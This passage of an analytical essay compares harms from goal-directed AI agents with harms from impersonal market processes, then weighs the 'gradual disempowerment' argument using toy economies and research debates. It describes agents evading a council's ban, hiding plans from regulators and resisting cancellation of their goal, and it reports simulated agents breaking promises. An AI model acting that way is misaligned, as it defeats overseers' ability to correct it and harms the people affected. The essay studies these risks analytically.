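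Christiano's argument also applies only to the people whom the AI serves. A delivery firm could serve its shareholders perfectly and still cut its couriers' pay to £3.50. Even shareholders are at risk if the AI pursues a higher share price instead of their interests. Another commenter gave the example of a firm that makes its customers dependent and then exploits them. A shareholder who is also a customer of such a firm may lose more as a customer than she gains as a shareholder.

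### Two towns

In one hypothetical town, Aston, a supermarket chain has told an AI agent to close the small food shops. In another, Burley, nobody wants to close any shops, but people buy their food through an app that ranks shops by predicted sales. The large shops already sell more, so they fill the first screen. A shop on that screen sells 20 baskets a day and any other shop sells 10, but a small shop needs to sell 15 to pay its rent. After a year both towns have lost their small shops, and a visitor could not tell from the result which town had the agent.

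Each council might instead try to block what is happening from the start. Aston's agent begins by selling bread and milk at a loss, so the council bans sales below cost. The agent still has its instruction and looks for another method. It might outbid the small shops for their leases or sign exclusive contracts with their suppliers. If the council announces the ban months in advance, the agent may buy the leases before the ban takes effect, or keep its plans out of documents that the council can read. The ban makes the job more expensive and may save some shops, but the council has to keep guessing what the agent will do next.

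Burley's council makes the app reserve part of the first screen for small shops. The shops sell 20 baskets a day and stay open. Closing them was never the formula's objective, so it doesn't search for another way to do it. When engineers retrain the formula on the new figures, it will predict higher sales for the small shops and may rank them well without the rule.

In the next case, there are no councils and each system has a kinder operator. Aston's new owner cancels the instruction. If the agent obeys, the shops survive, because nobody else was trying to close them. But an agent that still has the old goal has a reason to resist the change, because accepting it would mean closing fewer shops. Kenton and colleagues mention self-preservation and gathering resources as aims that systems with many different goals may come to share.

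In Burley, whether the app's new owner can save the shops by rewriting the formula depends on competition. She can if hers is the only app. Suppose instead that five apps compete, and hers earns £100,000 a month in commission and costs £97,000 to run. Giving space to small shops drives some customers to the other apps and loses her 5% of the commission, so a monthly profit of £3,000 becomes a loss of £2,000. She can continue only until her money runs out, and the other four apps still use the old ranking. The council's rule would work here if it bound all five apps.

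| | Aston's agent | Burley's five apps |
|---|---|---|
| Where the goal resides | In the agent's instructions or training | Each firm seeks commission, and no firm seeks closures |
| Who intends the result | The chain | Nobody |
| What happens when someone obstructs it | The agent looks for another route, perhaps in advance | The formula does not look for one, but trade may move to apps outside the rule |
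| Who can switch it off | The operator, unless the agent prevents it | Each owner can close one app, and the others carry on |
| How to detect it | Change what its actions achieve and see whether it adapts | Change who runs an app and see whether the result stays the same |
| What fixes it | A new goal or a shutdown | A rule for every firm, or weaker competition |

The Aston case doesn't depend on the chain's intention. If the chain had asked only for higher sales, the agent might have worked out for itself that closing the small shops was the cheapest way to get them. No person would then have intended the closures, but the agent would still have planned them and would still look for a way round the ban.

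Both kinds of detection are difficult. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Investigators can seldom replace a firm's owner to see what happens, so they have to compare towns or wait for a firm to leave, as Uber and Lyft did in Austin.

### When a firm keeps tuning the formula

Few real platforms leave a formula unchanged. Suppose Burley has one app, and after the council's rule its engineers test 20 page layouts and keep the one that earns the most commission. That layout happens to put a large advertisement above the small shops, whose sales fall to 12 baskets a day. The engineers may not notice this. If the council bans the advertisement, the next round of tests may produce another layout with the same effect.

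The formula by itself is still not an agent, but the formula and the firm's testing together are. If the firm were fined for every small shop that closed, the formula alone would produce the same ranking, but the firm would soon look for a layout that kept the shops open. A regulator who examined only the formula would therefore expect the council's rule to last longer than it did.

Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a proposal to stop feeds from manipulating their users. Under the proposal, engineers would reward the feed for clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for actual clicks, so that changing the user would not increase the reward. This works only if the model doesn't reflect the feed's influence, but engineers commonly train such models on past users, whom a feed has already influenced. If people began to respond differently to what the feed showed them, the predictions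 would change, and so would the recommendations. The feed would still be adapting to its own effect on people, although the proposal's diagram doesn't show this.

### When many agents compete

Suppose all five of Burley's apps hand over their rankings to AI agents, each told to maximise commission. The council then faces the difficulties of both towns. Every agent will look for ways round the council's rule, as Aston's does, and replacing one with a more benign agent will still achieve little because the other four will carry on as before. Pricing programs that learn to punish each other's price cuts have already produced something like this in simulations.

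In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that AI with general abilities may first appear as a group of less capable agents with complementary skills. Safety tests that examine one agent at a time would miss it. They propose keeping such agents in controlled markets with auditable records, reputations and oversight. Three months earlier, in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues had warned that an economy of AI agents was likely to arise without a plan and with few barriers between it and the human economy. They saw a risk of economic instability and more inequality, and suggested auctions that share resources fairly.

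These proposals regulate the market as well as the agents in it, which makes sense because no single agent causes the problem. But the systems they cover are only starting to appear. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) likewise relies on scenarios, including two about electricity grids and social welfare, to classify what could go wrong, and scenarios can't show how likely those failures are.

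### A simulated economy of AI agents

Zhang and Shang (2026) provide some very small-scale experimental evidence in *AI Agent Economics*. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six identical agents based on either GPT or DeepSeek. An agent starts with 38 units of energy and uses 3 a day, plus a little each time it calls the model. If it gains no more energy, it runs out by day 13 of 25 and stops participating. It can gain 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, but there are only three puzzles a day. The agents can send messages, give each other energy, stand for office and vote. Nobody told them how to treat one another.

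The main comparison used 12 of these worlds. In six, the elected agent decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but the winner was a figurehead and the system handed out the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang gave winners the power to allocate work in the first group, but the agents developed the bargaining around it. Where the winner had real power, the agents made 13 loans and ten promises of work, and traded a vote for a puzzle three times. Under figureheads, they made five loans but promised no work and traded no votes for puzzles. One candidate promised a voter a puzzle, won, gave the work to others, and later admitted breaking the promise.

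Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for work and one for energy. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. The average was 0.085 higher where the winner allocated the work, and winners gave themselves more of it. But under these allocators, work went unallocated on 2.7 fewer days, and the longest time that any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

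The result is fragile, because there were only three worlds for each combination of model and rule. Of the 400 possible ways to assign the two rules to the worlds, ten would give a difference at least this large, so p = 0.025, exactly the threshold Zhang and Shang had set in advance. Part of the inequality also follows from the design, because an elected agent can favour itself, which isn't possible with a lottery.

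In four further worlds, energy was only a number on display and no agent could run out. The agents transferred energy once, compared with 41 times in the matching worlds, but they still held 89 contested elections and made 36 promises of work. Zhang and Shang conclude that competition had shifted from survival to control of scarce work. Alternatively, the language models may have been trained on so much text about elections and deals that they reproduce them even when little is at stake.

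No agent had instructions to make the others unequal, so the inequality resembles Burley's closures more than Aston's. Zhang and Shang didn't replace an elected agent with a fairer one halfway through, which would have helped to show whether the inequality came from the agents who won election or from the office they held.

### Where the distinction breaks down

A company fits both descriptions. Its managers and clerks come and go while it continues to seek profit, so it is an agent-agnostic process. It also changes its prices when its customers change, so it is an agent. Critch notes that one could define some agents as processes of this kind that run on other agents, although he doesn't recommend this definition for his own stories.

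The number of agents an analyst finds also depends on how closely they look. Some learning systems have an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts the reward each action will bring. The actor follows the critic's predictions, and the critic adjusts those predictions only to make them accurate. Kenton and colleagues show that an analyst who models the critic as the only agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to change the outside world, when as a whole it clearly is. A firm can look equally harmless to someone who examines one department at a time. Their method can also find too few agents. It classified a person and a robot with a shared goal as one agent, so it might do the same with five apps that used one model for one objective.

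In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) focus less on how a system works than on what it does. They argue that some AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants and decide on loans, already function as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, though they don't claim that these systems are persons. This approach helps to identify which systems deserve attention, since a fixed credit-scoring formula can do as much harm as an agent. It helps less with choosing a remedy, because only the agent might resist being replaced.

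A market can pass Kenton and colleagues' test too. If Burley's council fined every app for each small shop that closed, the apps would change their rankings or be replaced by others that did. The market as a whole would have adapted to a change in the effects of its actions, much as the thermostat and its designers would. Like agents, markets can also adapt in advance, before firms have lost money, because their participants look ahead. For example, the price of tin can rise on the day a mine announces that it will close, long before any shortage. AI agents may add to a market's foresight.

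A market has no single place where somebody could change its goal. Flint's tree is similar. Its growth depends on its DNA, but every cell holds a copy, so altering one cell makes almost no difference. Burley's council has to change five rankings at once, whereas Aston's owner only has to cancel one instruction.

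## What happens when the systems no longer need people's work?

Burley's shops need customers with money to spend, however the apps rank them, and most customers get their money by working. This gives ordinary people some influence over a market that none of them controls. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people would lose this influence if AI could do their work, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

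### Being needed as a protection

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People protect their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also benefit from being needed, because firms depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
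3. AI could take over these contributions. Firms and governments could then neglect people at little cost to themselves, and deliberate acts would lose force too. A strike achieves nothing if software can do the strikers' jobs.
4. Firms and governments already gain from some things that harm people, such as selling addictive products, and AI would make them better at these.
5. A loss of influence in one sphere weakens resistance in the others. A firm that has replaced its workers, for example, can spend the savings on lobbying against limits on AI.
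6. If people lose influence in every sphere, they may be unable to win it back, and in the worst case they could not secure even food and shelter.

The argument in this section rests mostly on the idea that being needed protects people. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas who mostly work for the money, and she can pay them because somebody needs her work. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could do that other work too. Competition would push firms to adopt it, much as in Critch's production web.

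Governments have also needed people. Those that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator depends on police, who might refuse to shoot. Ideologies have needed people too, so one that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues cite a small precedent, "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out a similar character in models from other companies.

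Citizens may already have less political influence than the argument assumes. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If they are right, votes alone protect people rather poorly even now, which makes it more important that employers and governments need them.

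### An economy of 100 households

Suppose 100 households produce $10 million a year between them. Labour's share of income is 60%, so each household earns $60,000 in wages, and the other $4 million goes to whoever owns the land, machines and firms. The government takes 30% of wages and 10% of capital income. Automation then cuts labour's share to 10%, while output stays the same. With narrow ownership, ten households own all the capital. With broad ownership, every household owns an equal part. Incomes are before tax:

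| | Narrow, labour 60% | Narrow, labour 10% | Broad, labour 60% | Broad, labour 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each of 90 ordinary households | $60,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Income of each of the other ten | $460,000 | $910,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The 90 households' share of all income | 54% | 9% | 90% | 90% |
| Tax revenue | $2.2 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million | $1.2 million |
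| The 90 households' share of all tax | 74% | 22.5% | 90% | 90% |

A fall in labour's share of income is not a loss in itself, because nobody's income changes if ownership is broad. But if ownership is narrow, ordinary households lose five sixths of their spending power, and shops have much less reason to stock what those households want.

Revenue falls by 45% in both cases, because the government taxes capital more lightly than wages. It could make up the difference by raising the tax on capital income from 10% to about 21%. But under narrow ownership, more than three quarters of its money now comes from ten households, whose complaints it can't easily ignore. If foreigners owned all the capital and paid no tax on it, revenue would be only $300,000.

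The government could also tax capital income at 50% and share the proceeds equally. Each household would get $45,000. With wages untaxed, an ordinary household would have a total of $55,000, but nothing would be left for schools or roads. More than four fifths of that household's income would come from the government, which used to depend on such households for its taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden.

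If output rises sixfold, a 10% share is again worth $60,000 per household. Ordinary households have then lost nothing in absolute terms, but under narrow ownership they still receive only 9% of all income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and warn that it could become absolute where people compete with AI for scarce things. Suppose a household spends $15,000 of its $60,000 on rent and energy. If firms that run AI bid up the price of land and power as fast as output grows, the same home and heating will cost $90,000. The household could not afford that on its income, even though software and entertainment may be almost free by then.

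### Would labour's share really collapse?

The answer depends mostly on whether AI complements human work or replaces it. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, combine human thinking, H, and AI into a single input:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω),

where β is the weight on human thinking and ω measures how easily one can replace the other. If pay follows contribution, people receive this fraction of what the input earns:

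βH^ω / (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω).

Suppose β is one half and the amount of AI grows from equal to H to 99 times H. If ω = −1, production needs both human thinking and AI, and people's fraction rises from 50% to 99% because human thinking has become the scarce input. If ω = 1, AI can replace people completely, and their fraction falls to 1%.

The economist Philip Trammell explains past wage growth by the way tools and labour complement each other. When hammers are plentiful and there are too few hands to use them, hammers lose value and hands gain it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell concludes that Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit was probably wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

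Growiec and colleagues define transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, so ω is positive by definition once it arrives. In the model, almost all income then goes to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots, which supports the claim that wages would lose most of their share of income if AI could replace people at everything. The model can't show whether AI will reach that point, or how long customers would keep paying extra for a human nurse or musician.

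Pay can also rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates, from data on twelve industrial countries, that further automation would lower labour's share and raise average wages. In the 100-household economy, labour would earn $6.5 million from 50% of $13 million, compared with $6 million from 60% of $10 million. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income near full automation depends on two quantities multiplied together, one for the work left to people and one for how productive the economy is. If the first halves each time the second doubles, labour income stays the same while its share of total income shrinks towards zero.

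Some households can lose from automation even when total consumption rises, though. In one scenario in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption by 18% and the capital stock by 63%, yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would have without it. They have almost no capital income to make up for lower wages. A tax that stopped automation would protect those wages but give up the gains, so the study points to broader ownership or transfers instead.

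American ownership is much closer to the narrow case than the broad one. If 10% of households owned all wealth equally, the Gini coefficient for wealth would be 0.9. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

So far, labour's share of output is falling slowly. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 53.0% in the US nonfarm business sector, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It fell 1.6% over the year, according to the official series, FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). At that rate, the share would take about a century to reach 10%. Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation over the same year, as *Resolving the automation paradox* would predict. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh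 record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and globalisation, and more recently to automation and possibly AI. The 60% that Kulveit and colleagues quote comes from a different measure, so the gap between 60% and 53% is not a recent fall.

### Would governments run short of money, or of reasons to care?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that as capital's share of output approaches 100%, the maximum share of output that a government can raise by taxing wages approaches zero. They suggest that governments then rely on taxing consumption, because such a tax applies to spending whether the money comes from wages or capital. In the 100-household economy, a 22% tax on spending would raise the original $2.2 million at either labour share, as long as households spent all their income.

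That tax would also fail if AI systems absorbed most resources themselves, for instance by building ever more computers, because no person would be buying anything. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. They compare the problem to harvesting, where taking more today leaves less to grow for tomorrow. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%. Their analysis assumes a government that wants to raise money for people's benefit, which Kulveit and colleagues think could change.

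A calculation in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, suggests that US tax revenue is fairly safe. Because the economy keeps growing, labour's share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 21% within ten years to leave revenue below its starting level. But the growth in this calculation, about 4% a year, must include inflation, so revenue that only held its dollar value would pay for less each year. The government might also have many more unemployed people to support. ITIF calls the scenario implausible mainly because displaced workers have always moved into new jobs, and the disagreement is about whether AI would take those jobs too.

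Wossnig (2026) finds in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that who owns the wealth matters more than the total. With no intervention, the Gini coefficient for wealth in the simulation settles at about 0.63. Wealth taxes lower it to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income barely changes it. If the government promises a basic income without enough tax to fund it, its debt grows faster than the economy.

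Wossnig also compares a country that owns its AI with one that pays foreign firms to use theirs. The foreign owners collect a licence fee worth about an eighth of output, which could double if AI took over whole jobs. A wealth tax on residents doesn't cover this fee, so the country has to tax it before it leaves. The simulation assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so it leaves out a slump in which firms sell less because ordinary households have stopped buying.

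Whether governments would still care about their citizens is harder to model. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so need little from their citizens. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a possible "intelligence curse", in which every industry needs as few workers as an oilfield because owners can use AI instead. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the units of text that AI models process and urges governments to legislate before they lose the incentive.

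*Position* overstates the parallel when it says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudis and Omanis don't, although they have few political rights, so their situation is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting states tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remained one. This suggests that rules made while a government still needs its people can last, which supports the advice to legislate early.

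### Could people live on capital and taxes?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might concentrate power, accepts that wages could end but doubts that people would lose economic power. He argues that income that no longer goes to workers would go to owners, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, so they wouldn't need to be clever to keep up. If AI systems earned wages, competition between copies would push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, leaving little to save, and governments could tax the rest.

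Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is less secure than it looks. An investor has to hold the right assets while the economy changes radically, and England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists despite a strong start. Property and tax-funded payments also last only as long as the state enforces them. Davidson answered that property already depends on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. In the broad-ownership columns, if the state seized all capital, each household would lose 40% of its income when labour's share was 60%, and 90% when it was 10%.

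In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz also asks why anyone should expect today's property rights to survive superintelligent AI. He quotes Oliver Habryka's remark that such rights have not historically been robust to changes this large.

Kulveit also argued that people can own an income in name only. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer decides how to spend the money. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way knowing what could happen if they refused. The history shows that people can lose control of something they still formally own, but it is poor evidence that they wouldn't notice.

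Davidson's case is good for people who own a fair amount of capital. For the 90 households in the narrow case, the outcome depends on taxes, and so on whether their votes still influence the government. *How to Count AIs* (2026) answers a similar worry by saying that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The 90 households outnumber the owners by nine to one. But a government that ignored their votes today would face strikes, unpaid taxes and perhaps soldiers who refused its orders. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove those consequences while elections continued.

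### Would AI advisers warn people in time?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that people would lose control if each of them had a capable AI that honestly served their interests. Shareholders, ministers and voters could ask their AIs whether they were about to lose power, and most would act on the answer. Davidson adds that a gradual process gives people years to watch and respond. Greenblatt's argument applies to everybody the point Christiano made about a firm's board in his reply to the production web.

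Kulveit's main answer is that most AI will work for institutions such as ministries and companies, not for individuals. He imagines a citizen's AI that politely confirms the danger and says that avoiding it would take a massive reform of government. It then declines to help, because its overseers would treat helping as an attempt to destabilise the state.

Steven Byrnes, another researcher, doubts that good advice would be enough. Leaders often ignore the good advice they already get, and an AI that follows its user's wishes may withhold bad news if the user doesn't want to hear it. Some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone follows the advice. For example, a race between governments will continue if half of them let their AI negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse.

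Honest advisers would make the worst outcome much less likely, since few people would ignore a warning that they were about to starve. They would help less against a slow relative loss, where each step brings a benefit now and the harm falls on somebody else or comes decades later. Firms also might not sell frank advice if customers preferred flattery, as the experiments with simulated users suggest some would.

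### Power in the hands of a few people

Davidson thinks the more likely danger is that a small number of people end up with nearly all the power. Citizens might lose their influence, but it is hard to see how the heads of the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs if their AI did what they wanted. They are few enough to make a deal and would have good reason to. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

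Kulveit replies that leaders have less personal control than this assumes. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution in return for money and status, and the institution replaces anyone who stops serving it. Another of his co-authors suggests that some leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards. Davidson would say that an AI that ignored people's interests after the handover was badly designed, so the dispute is partly about what counts as an AI that does what people want.

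The difference hardly matters to the 90 ordinary households. Growiec and colleagues show that income held by autonomous AI has the same effect on inequality within a country as income held by foreigners, because residents receive neither. The difference matters more for the remedy. Broader ownership and stronger courts would help if a few people hold the power, but if owners no longer control the institutions, new owners would face the same problem.

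### Is a peaceful loss of power bad?

Some critics accept that people may lose relative power but deny that this must harm them. European aristocrats became a much smaller part of the economy during the industrial revolution, but many lived better than their grandparents, and almost everyone else gained. Retired people do no paid work and live on savings and pensions protected by law. Any single person is already helpless against the rest of humanity and rarely worries about it. One critic adds that AI systems may have interests that deserve moral weight, in which case a future that serves only people isn't obviously the best one.

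Another reader asked whether chimpanzees could have protected their forests by passing a law. The comparison with retired people has a similar weakness. Workers pay for pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old, and retired people can vote in a state that still needs its citizens. AI systems would have no such reason to look after people unless somebody had designed them to.

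The critics are right that people can live well on a smaller share of a much larger economy, as the sixfold growth in the 100-household example showed. They would need secure rights to the things that don't become cheap, above all land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider this a great loss because people could no longer decide what most of the world's resources are used for, though someone who cares mainly about living standards could reasonably disagree.

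### Beyond dependence on platforms

Uber can replace any one driver within minutes, but if every driver in a city logged off, most of the service would stop, which is why campaigns such as #DeclineNow have some chance of working. Drivers who leave can also look for other jobs. The claim about gradual disempowerment concerns a world in which driverless cars make the trips and AI does the other jobs too. Drivers could then strike without delaying any passengers. Evidence from today's platforms can't settle whether the claim is true, because all of it comes from systems that still need people.

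Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things to measure, including AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that they make. Changes in pay, ownership and government would also bear on the claim:

| | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employment and real pay fall while output grows fast | Displaced people keep finding work at similar pay |
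| Ownership | A shrinking group receives the gains, or firms run by AI stop answering to shareholders | Pension funds, public funds or households own a growing part of AI firms |
| Government | States that live on taxes from AI firms cut services and rights more than similar states | Voters win higher taxes on capital and keep them |

Labour's share of income alone is a weak indicator, because it falls just as far when ownership is broad and nobody is worse off. Rising wages aren't decisive either, because in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages grow while people can still do some tasks that AI can't, then collapse shortly before full automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and a long pause would give people time to spread ownership and change the tax system.

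If the theory allowed wages to follow any trend until they collapsed, it would be nearly impossible to test in time. Researchers can address this by comparing industries, because some will automate almost completely years before the rest. They can check whether people who used to work in those industries lose their say over local taxes, planning and schools as well as their jobs.
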